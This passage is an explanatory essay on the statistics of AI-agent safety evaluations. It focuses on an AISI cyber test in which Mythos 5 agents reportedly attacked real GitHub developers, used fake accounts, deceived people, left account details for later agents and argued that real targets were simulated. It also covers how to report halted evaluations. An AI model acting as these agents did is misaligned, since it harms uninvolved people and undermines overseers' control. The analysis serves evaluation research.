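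But the test is a fair comparison only if the two models worked under the same conditions, and the misconfigured prompts may mean that they did not. Suppose both models take unsanctioned actions in 25% of rollouts with a misconfigured prompt and in 3% of the others. If 35 of the 43 Mythos 5 rollouts had such a prompt and none of the GPT-5.6 Sol rollouts did, the expected counts would be nine and one, the same as the observed counts, even though the models did not differ.

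That split is invented, and AISI's post does not give the real one. AISI says some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so the prompts cannot fully explain the behavior.

The models may also have had different instructions about the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report explains that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. But OpenAI said that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions consisted of going online in ways that its main prompt prohibited, according to *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian article in The Insider that cites Reuters. Both accounts could also be true of a single prompt that restricted how the agents connected to the internet but not what they did there.

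The test also gives every affected rollout the same weight, even though the conduct varied in kind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used outside internet services to support its attack on the simulated network, and that four Mythos 5 rollouts independently did the same. Counting only this kind of conduct gives 4 of 43 rollouts for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a p-value of about 0.37. The evidence that Mythos 5 was worse therefore comes mainly from other conduct, including the attempts to deceive people, which AISI attributes only to Mythos 5.

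The halt cut some rollouts short, so ten of 122 is a minimum for the full set. If the GPT-5.6 Sol rollouts tended to start later, they had less time to go wrong. Comparing the hours each model ran would help, but AISI's post does not give them.

The behaviour began three days before the alert, so AISI did not halt the evaluation at the first event. Stopping there would have made the estimated rate several times too high on average. After the alert, AISI searched all 122 rollouts using an automated scan and expert review.

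The five models with no unsanctioned actions had 44 rollouts between them, or about nine each, which is also too few to conclude that they are safer than Mythos 5. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have nine clean rollouts about 12% of the time, and with five such models there would be a nearly even chance that at least one did.

### Agents that reused another agent's work

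Fisher's test also requires the rollouts to be independent, and some were not. AISI used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems, but all the agents had access to the same public internet. One Mythos 5 agent left account details and instructions there for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's post does not give the number of agents that did this, but even one or two would affect the comparison between the models. If one of the nine affected Mythos 5 rollouts would have been clean without the earlier agent's help, the p-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.04. If two would have been clean, it would rise to about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

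The same material could have distorted the comparison of the ranges. An agent that finds a working account has a head start over one that has to create its own, and later rollouts can find more of this material than earlier ones. If most of the rollouts on the new range came later, that range would look easier than it is.

An evaluator who knew which agents had used material left by earlier agents could treat each linked group as a single observation, but that would not show what the later agents would have done on their own. To learn that, the evaluators would have to rerun the later agents without the material, much of which AISI and GitHub have since removed.

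### Why 19 actions are not 19 observations

Counting actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, makes the evidence for a difference between the models look stronger than counting rollouts does. If each of the 19 actions had been equally likely to come from any of the two models' 78 rollouts, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, which is a tenth of the p-value from counting rollouts.

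The calculation is wrong because the actions within a rollout depend on each other. AISI describes the 19 as connected behaviours that came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. Once that agent had committed to an unsanctioned plan, it took further steps to make the plan work, including some in response to people's objections. The later actions show how persistent the agent was, but they provide little evidence of how often agents adopt such plans.

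The number of actions also depends on how reviewers divide an agent's conduct into actions. If an agent sends the same deceptive message to two people, one reviewer may record one action and another may record two. The p-value from counting actions would change, even though the agent's behaviour and the number of rollouts are the same.

An average number of actions per rollout would be hard to interpret, because one unusual rollout could account for much of it. Counting affected rollouts avoids this problem but gives a minor violation the same weight as a long campaign. A better report would give the number of affected rollouts and the most serious action in each.

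### Replaying one decision many times

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate studies of the incident. Both organizations ran new experiments rather than relying only on the original rollouts.

Anthropic replayed the most serious attack by having models continue from a particular point in the transcript, and recorded whether they began the attack. Mythos 5 began it in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% under similar conditions, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

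This experiment avoids most of the problems in the comparison of 43 rollouts with 35. Every model starts from the same history, so a misconfigured prompt or another agent's leftovers cannot affect one model more often than another. Researchers also measure the same outcome for every model, which is whether it starts this particular attack. If each replay starts from a fresh copy of the environment, the replays are independent, and researchers can run as many as they need.

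Kumari does not give the number of replays. The smallest counts that round to 83% and 13% are 5 of 6 and 1 of 8, and even these would give a p-value of about 0.03, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the model at 13% is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of replays matters more for estimating the size of the gap. With 5 attacks in 6 replays, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would run from 36% to nearly 100%, compared with about 74% to 90% for 83 attacks in 100.

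### Why the replay rate is not a rate for whole rollouts

The figure of 83% does not mean that Mythos 5 attacks in 83% of rollouts. It applies to agents that have already reached the chosen point, and most never do. The rate for whole rollouts is:

P(attack) = P(reach the point) × P(attack | reach the point) + P(attack without reaching it)

If one rollout in 40 reached a point like this one, and 83% of those went on to attack, the first term would be only about 2%. The researchers also wanted to explain the attack, so they had reason to examine a point that came before it. A point picked at random from the 43 rollouts would probably give a much lower rate.

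Conversely, a low rate at one point can make a model look safer than it is. In a long rollout, an agent makes many decisions at which it could go beyond its task. If it had an independent 2% chance of doing so at each of 50 decisions, it would do so at least once in 64% of rollouts. One of the other models might never attack from the point where Mythos 5 did but still have a weakness at another point.

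The replay also makes the other models continue from a situation that Mythos 5's choices created. On their own, they might have solved the task, given up or tried something else well before that point. Their replay rates measure how they respond to this history, which helps explain the incident but does not predict what they would do from the start of the task.

To estimate a rate for whole rollouts, evaluators would have to run new rollouts from the first step, with the same prompt and environment for every model and no shared access to the outside world. Replays take much less compute because each one skips the hours of work that led up to the decision, so they are better suited to testing how a specific change affects that decision.

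### What AISI's own replays found

AISI ran its replays in simulated copies of the original evaluation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). According to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful.

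They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. This was a controlled comparison with one change between the arms, which the halted evaluation lacked. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, the new information should have made attacks less common, but the attack rate did not fall.

The published abstract and the news report don't give the number of trials, so it is hard to tell how large an effect the researchers could have missed. With 30 replays of each summary, they would miss a fall from 83% to 60% about half the time. But they repeated the test with several edits, which makes a large effect less likely.

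Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. According to The Indian Express, it never made the opposite error of arguing that a simulated target was real. If the errors were ordinary confusion, some of them should have favoured stopping.

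AISI could not tell from the original traces whether the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. In a passage quoted by iTnews, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, but it still appears to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the test. On its own, that trace could be read as an honest mistake. The replays make this explanation much weaker, because correcting the mistake did not change the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

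AISI found similar results in other models from several developers, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. These results are compatible with the low rates Anthropic reported for three other models, because the two studies used different starting points and possibly different models, and AISI gave its agents a summary while Anthropic continued from a transcript.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested. A lower attack rate in a replay fits both, since a model that recognises the replay as a test may hold back for that reason alone. Researchers could vary how realistic the replay looks and check whether the rate changes, but the result with Mythos 5 shows a limit to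 that approach, because what a model writes about whether a situation is real may not determine its actions.

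## What to check before reporting partial results

Outsiders cannot compare AISI's two cyber ranges because the institute's incident report does not give the number of rollouts planned or completed on each. A team that halts its own evaluation has those numbers or can recover them from its logs. It can decide what to report by checking, in order, the original plan, the number of rollouts, the cause of the halt, the match between the arms, and the state of the scoring. Each answer limits what the team can claim.

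### What the reporting standards require

Medicine has the most developed rules for reporting a study that stopped early. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised medical trial should contain, including the reason the trial ended (item 23b). The companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, adds that the report should disclose who made the decision, any outside factors that affected it, and the funder's role. In an agent evaluation, the funder may be the company that built the agent.

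CONSORT is a guide to reporting, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade a trial's quality. A team could report every CONSORT item even if its comparison were badly designed.

The CONSERVE 2021 statement, also written for medicine, covers trials changed by the COVID-19 pandemic or other extenuating circumstances. It defines these as unavoidable situations that investigators and funders do not usually control, according to *Research interrupted*, an account of a rehabilitation trial that paused enrolment during the pandemic. The statement applies only if the changes could meaningfully affect the study, for example its validity or statistical power.

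The form in the CONSERVE Group's *CONSERVE Checklists* (2026) has four main parts. Researchers describe the circumstances, explain the important changes with a timeline, name the people who planned and approved the changes, and state how any interim data influenced the changes. In the last part, they also state whether anyone examined the data by arm. The form separates impacts, which the researchers could not control, from mitigating strategies, which they chose. If a power failure interrupts 60 rollouts, the interruption is an impact and restarting them with a longer time limit is a mitigating strategy. A team that stops because the treatment arm is ahead has no extenuating circumstance to report and should explain its decision under CONSORT's item 23b.

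*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes that agent researchers publish a rollout card with each score. The card contains the rollout records, the rule used to compute the score from them, and a "drops manifest" that lists what the score left out. It covers the rollouts and their scoring in more detail than CONSORT does, but a report on a halted evaluation also needs to state who decided to stop and why, which CONSORT covers.

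### The original plan and the count of rollouts

The plan should list the arms, tasks, attempts, running order, stopping rule and analysis. If the team never wrote one, the run's configuration file may list the tasks, arms and attempts. A dated copy of that file shows which rollouts were planned, but not how the team meant to analyse them.

The plan's date matters because a team can shrink a plan to fit its results. The invented evaluation completed 150 of 240 planned rollouts. If the team rewrote the plan after the halt to cover one attempt at each short task in each arm, it would need only 60 rollouts, all of them complete. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) calls this kind of omission "silent subsetting", which means evaluating part of a benchmark without saying so or without explaining how that part was chosen.

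A dated plan lets the team state how much of the evaluation is missing and which analyses it intended. A team that has no such plan can still describe the completed rollouts, but it should call any comparison exploratory.

The team then accounts for every planned rollout by arm, task group and phase. The CONSORT checklist includes a similar count of patients, with the number assigned to each arm, the number analysed, and the losses and exclusions with reasons. For agents, the count should separate rollouts that never started, were in flight, ended in an error or completed, and show how many of the completed ones have scores and reviews. In the example, 150 completed, 60 in-flight and 30 unstarted rollouts add up to the planned 240. A lower total suggests the software dropped some rollouts, and a higher one suggests some ran twice.

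Teams usually have to build this count from the logs. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that reports failed, errored or skipped runs alongside the main score. Most of the repositories dropped failures without showing how many there were.

They also compared two coding agents that used the same GPT-4o model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no solution to 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none to 4. Counting the missing submissions as failures puts Agentless 15.6 percentage points ahead. Excluding them cuts its lead to 13.3 points, because exclusion helps the agent that more often submitted nothing.

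If every task group has outcomes in both arms, the team may be able to estimate the effect over the planned set, provided the remaining checks pass. If one arm lacks a whole group, the team can compare the arms only on the tasks they share. The comparison can be unfair even when both arms are missing the same number of rollouts. For example, if the first arm loses 20 rollouts to a network fault and the second loses 20 to crashes the agent caused, only the second arm has lost mostly failures.

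### Who stopped the run and what they had seen

Alerts, team messages and access logs for the live results page can help establish why the run stopped. If an operator stopped it, the team should ask them promptly which scores or traces they had seen, because the logs may show that someone opened a page but not what influenced the decision.

Medical reports often omit how the decision to stop a trial was made. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment appeared to work. Of the trial reports, 45 omitted the interim analysis that led to the stop, and 48 omitted whether a stopping rule informed the decision.

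If the run stopped for a reason unrelated to the results, the team doesn't need to correct for informative stopping, but it should still report any interim looks at the data, as CONSORT recommends. If a planned rule stopped the run, the team should use the interval designed for that rule. If someone stopped the run without such a rule after seeing a difference between the arms, an ordinary p-value would be misleading. The team can still publish the scores and explain why the run was stopped, but it should not present the difference as the result of a significance test.

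Sometimes nobody can establish what the operator knew, especially if a shared screen showed a live average. It is safer to assume the operator had seen the average.

### Whether the arms and scores are comparable

Next, the team lists the tasks with outcomes in both arms and compares them with the missing tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, did this in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) when some of its results were incomplete. It tested OpenAI's o3 model at several levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks in one set and got 82% of those right. At medium effort, it scored 53% on the same set. Subtracting one figure from the other would make it look as if more effort added 29 points.

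The foundation found that answers returned early were more accurate than later ones. The unanswered tasks also tended to be ones that lower-compute models were less likely to solve. The foundation kept the high-effort score off its leaderboard. Comparing other agents' results on the missing and completed tasks is an easy way to check whether the missing ones are harder.

The ARC Prize Foundation described the partial scores as at best an upper bound on performance. That is plausible given the two patterns it found, but it assumes the missing tasks are harder. With about 30 correct answers and 63 missing ones, the full score could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. The medium-effort score falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the scores alone which setting was better.

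The arms' dates also need to be compared. CONSORT's item 23a requires the dates of recruitment and follow-up, partly because patient care changes over time. An agent report should give the dates of the first and last rollout in each arm and the date of scoring. It must also disclose if the arms ran at different times.

The team confirms that every completed rollout has a final score, that the same scorer version produced all the scores, and that the planned human review took place. If nobody has reviewed the scores, "passed the automatic checks" is more accurate than "solved the task".

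### Choosing the strongest claim

The table applies these checks to the invented evaluation. Suppose the team dated its plan the day before the first rollout, a power failure stopped the evaluation, and nobody had looked at the scores before then.

| Check | What the team finds | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 240 rollouts over 60 tasks, dated before the run | An exact statement of what is missing |
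| Count | All 120 control rollouts completed, but only 30 of 120 treatment rollouts, none of them long | No estimate of the effect over all 60 tasks |
| Cause | A power failure before anyone saw the scores | No correction for informative stopping needed |
| Tasks and dates | Both arms have outcomes for 30 short tasks, but the treatment arm ran later | A comparison on short tasks that states the order of the arms |
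| Scoring | One automatic scorer and no human review | Automatic pass rates only |

The most we can still claim about the instruction is that the two arms had the same automatic pass rate on short tasks, give or take 18 points. Individual traces can still support claims about what the agent did, whether or not the comparison is valid.

The team also has to decide whether the comparison is worth reporting. It is if the shared tasks answer a question someone would have asked before the halt. A developer whose users give the agent only short tasks might want this result, although a margin of error of 18 points either way is too wide for most decisions. If the shared tasks were an arbitrary remainder, such as the first 11 in alphabetical order, the team should publish the counts without a comparison. In either case, the original question about all 60 tasks remains undecided, and *ParEvalLayer*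 would record that as an abstention.

### Resuming a halted run

A team that resumes the run can pool old and new rollouts if everything that affects the results is unchanged, including the model version, prompts, tools, limits, scorers and internet access.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of each run because providers can replace a model without changing its name. They also ask for a digest of the agent's environment, an identifier calculated from its contents, because a label such as "latest" can refer to different software from one day to the next. None of the eight agent benchmark papers in their audit gave a digest. Masters and colleagues note that numerical precision, scheduler defaults and library versions can also change before a rerun. A team can check most of these when it runs a downloadable model on its own machines, but often can't when it uses a hosted model.

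If only the scorer has changed, the team can rescore all the old traces. A change in the agent or its environment requires new rollouts in both arms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives a medical example of a treatment changing mid-trial. In January 2000, supply problems forced a temporary nationwide replacement of one component of a vaccine being given in a trial. The new component caused different local reactions, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

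Running only the missing rollouts can favour one arm. In the example, all 90 missing rollouts belong to the treatment arm. Suppose that during the pause the provider updates the model, which raises success by 10 points on every task. Three-quarters of the treatment arm would then benefit from the update, but none of the control arm would. The instruction would appear to add 7.5 points. In general, if the update changes success by d points on every task:

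false effect = (share of treatment rollouts run after the change − share of control rollouts run after the change) × d

The interleaved version of the evaluation has equal shares in both arms, so the false effect is zero.

The team might test for such a change by repeating 60 control rollouts, half short and half long, and comparing them with the original 120. The measured difference would be uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the test would miss a real 10-point change about 70% of the time. Finding no significant change is therefore a weak reason to pool the rollouts.

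Repeating the whole comparison would take 400 hours of agent work, while running only the missing rollouts would take 190. Repeating the control arm and finishing the treatment arm would take 390 hours, because nearly all the missing work is on long tasks. That is only 10 hours less than repeating everything, which is not worth mixing two model versions within the treatment arm.

Repeating only the failed rollouts is worse because it raises the success rate even if nothing has changed. If the team reruns every failed treatment rollout once and keeps the better result, success rises from 80% to 96% on short tasks and from 40% to 64% on long ones. The treatment arm would average 80% and appear 20 points better than the control arm. Applying the rule to both arms removes this advantage, but then the evaluation measures success within two attempts.

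Rerunning rollouts that an operator cancelled because they looked stuck has a similar effect, but rerunning those interrupted by a power failure is fair. The team should set one rule for both arms, based on why a rollout was interrupted, and keep the original traces.

Deciding whether to resume can also introduce bias. A team that accepts a favourable partial result but resumes after an unfavourable one is using a stopping rule, even if it never wrote one down. If anyone has compared the arms on partial results, the final analysis has to count that comparison as an interim look.

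### Two reports of the same run

This report of the invented evaluation is misleading, although every number in it is correct:

> A planning instruction raised our agent's success rate from 60% to 80% (p = 0.02). A technical problem ended the evaluation slightly early, but 150 rollouts across 60 tasks had already finished. Although preliminary, the results suggest that planning makes the agent more reliable.

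A sound report of the same data is longer:

> We planned 240 rollouts: two attempts at each of 60 tasks, with and without a planning instruction. The control arm ran first. A power failure stopped the evaluation 25 minutes into the treatment arm, before anyone had looked at the scores. By then, all 120 control rollouts had finished, but only 30 of 120 treatment rollouts had, all of them first attempts at short tasks. On short tasks, 48 of 60 control rollouts and 24 of 30 treatment rollouts passed the automatic checks, a difference of 0 points (95% interval −18 to +18, treating rollouts as independent). Nobody has reviewed these scores. We draw no conclusion about the effect across all 60 tasks, which the missing results could put anywhere from −40 to +35 points. We have published the logs and will repeat both arms together.

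| Misleading phrase | What the sound report has instead | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "raised" | "We draw no conclusion about the effect across all 60 tasks" | The verb claims that the instruction caused the difference |
| "success rate" | "passed the automatic checks" | Nobody has reviewed the scores |
| "from 60% to 80%" | Counts for short tasks in both arms | The 60% includes long tasks and the 80% does not |
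| "p = 0.02" | An interval for short tasks and bounds for the full set | The test allows for chance but not for the different task mix |
| "A technical problem" | A power failure "before anyone had looked at the scores" | Readers can judge whether the results influenced the halt |
| "slightly early" | "only 30 of 120 treatment rollouts" | Three-quarters of the treatment arm is missing |
| "150 rollouts across 60 tasks" | "no long task has a treatment result" | The treatment results cover only 30 tasks |
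| "Although preliminary" | A plan to repeat both arms | "Preliminary" suggests a rough estimate of a real gain, but this gain comes from the task mix |

The statement about repeating both arms follows *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, which was written for trials of social and psychological treatments. The paper asks authors to say whether they plan to keep collecting outcomes and whether they chose any stopping rule in advance.

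### When only the published text is available

A journalist or reviewer cannot inspect the logs, but can ask for the numbers that would expose the most common errors:

- the number of rollouts planned in each arm, and the date of the plan
- the number completed in each arm, by task group
- the complete arm's score on only the tasks that the other arm finished
- the number of missing rollouts that the authors counted as failures, left out or ran again
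- the dates and model version for each arm
- the name or role of whoever stopped the run, and which results they had seen
- the share of scores that a person reviewed

If the authors will answer only one question, the best one to ask is how the complete arm scored on the tasks both arms finished. In the example, the 20-point gain would disappear when the arms were compared on those tasks alone.

You can sometimes tell from the published percentages that rollouts are missing. For example, 120 pass-or-fail rollouts per arm can't give an arm a success rate of 81.1%, because 97 successes would be 80.8% and 98 would be 81.7%. A rate of 81.1% could come from 30 successes in 37 rollouts. A mismatch is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove an error, because weighted averages and partial credit can produce other percentages.

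Missing details are common and do not by themselves suggest bad faith. On a disclosure scale from 0 to 1, Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave eight agent benchmark papers an average of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact figures are uncertain.

If the authors won't say which tasks each version of the agent finished, attributing the gain to them is not enough. Readers of "The company says planning improved success by 20 points" will still remember the 20-point gain. A better version would be: "The company stopped its test early and would not say which tasks each version of the agent had finished, so its figures do not show whether the planning instruction helps." When The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the incomplete o3 results, it put dashes in the table in place of the high-effort scores and explained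 that the model had tended to answer the easier tasks.

Even a short news item has room for the basic facts about partial results. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, a medical guideline, recommends that an abstract state whether the trial is still running, which recruitment period the data cover and, if the trial stopped early, why.

### Disclosing a halt without claiming an effect

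A team can disclose that it stopped an evaluation early and publish the data without claiming to know the treatment's effect. Withholding unfinished comparisons could hide useful evidence, and teams might do it selectively, publishing halted runs that favour their product and calling the others too incomplete to report.

The ARC Prize Foundation published its incomplete o3 results and explained why they were unrepresentative, but did not claim that high effort beat medium effort.

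Researchers can also use released records to answer questions the original team didn't study. Masters and colleagues reanalysed data from a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. Without running the agents again, they found that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses whose text looked safe came with a forbidden tool call. The traces from a halted evaluation could be equally useful, including those from rollouts that were still running when it stopped.

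The main risk of disclosure is that someone will quote a partial score without its explanation. A team can reduce this risk by reporting each task group separately and not calculating an overall average for an incomplete arm. In the example, it would report 24 of 30 for treatment rollouts on short tasks and "no results" for those on long tasks. Readers could still divide 24 by 30, but the numbers would be labeled "short tasks."

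Some traces contain private data or working cyber attacks, and a team may have good reason to withhold them. A rollout card allows this if the team lists what it removed and why. However, Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the cards do not prevent selective reporting, since a team can still choose which runs to publish. Public registration before the first rollout, which medical researchers are asked to report under CONSORT's item 2, would let outsiders find missing runs by comparing the registered plans with the published results.
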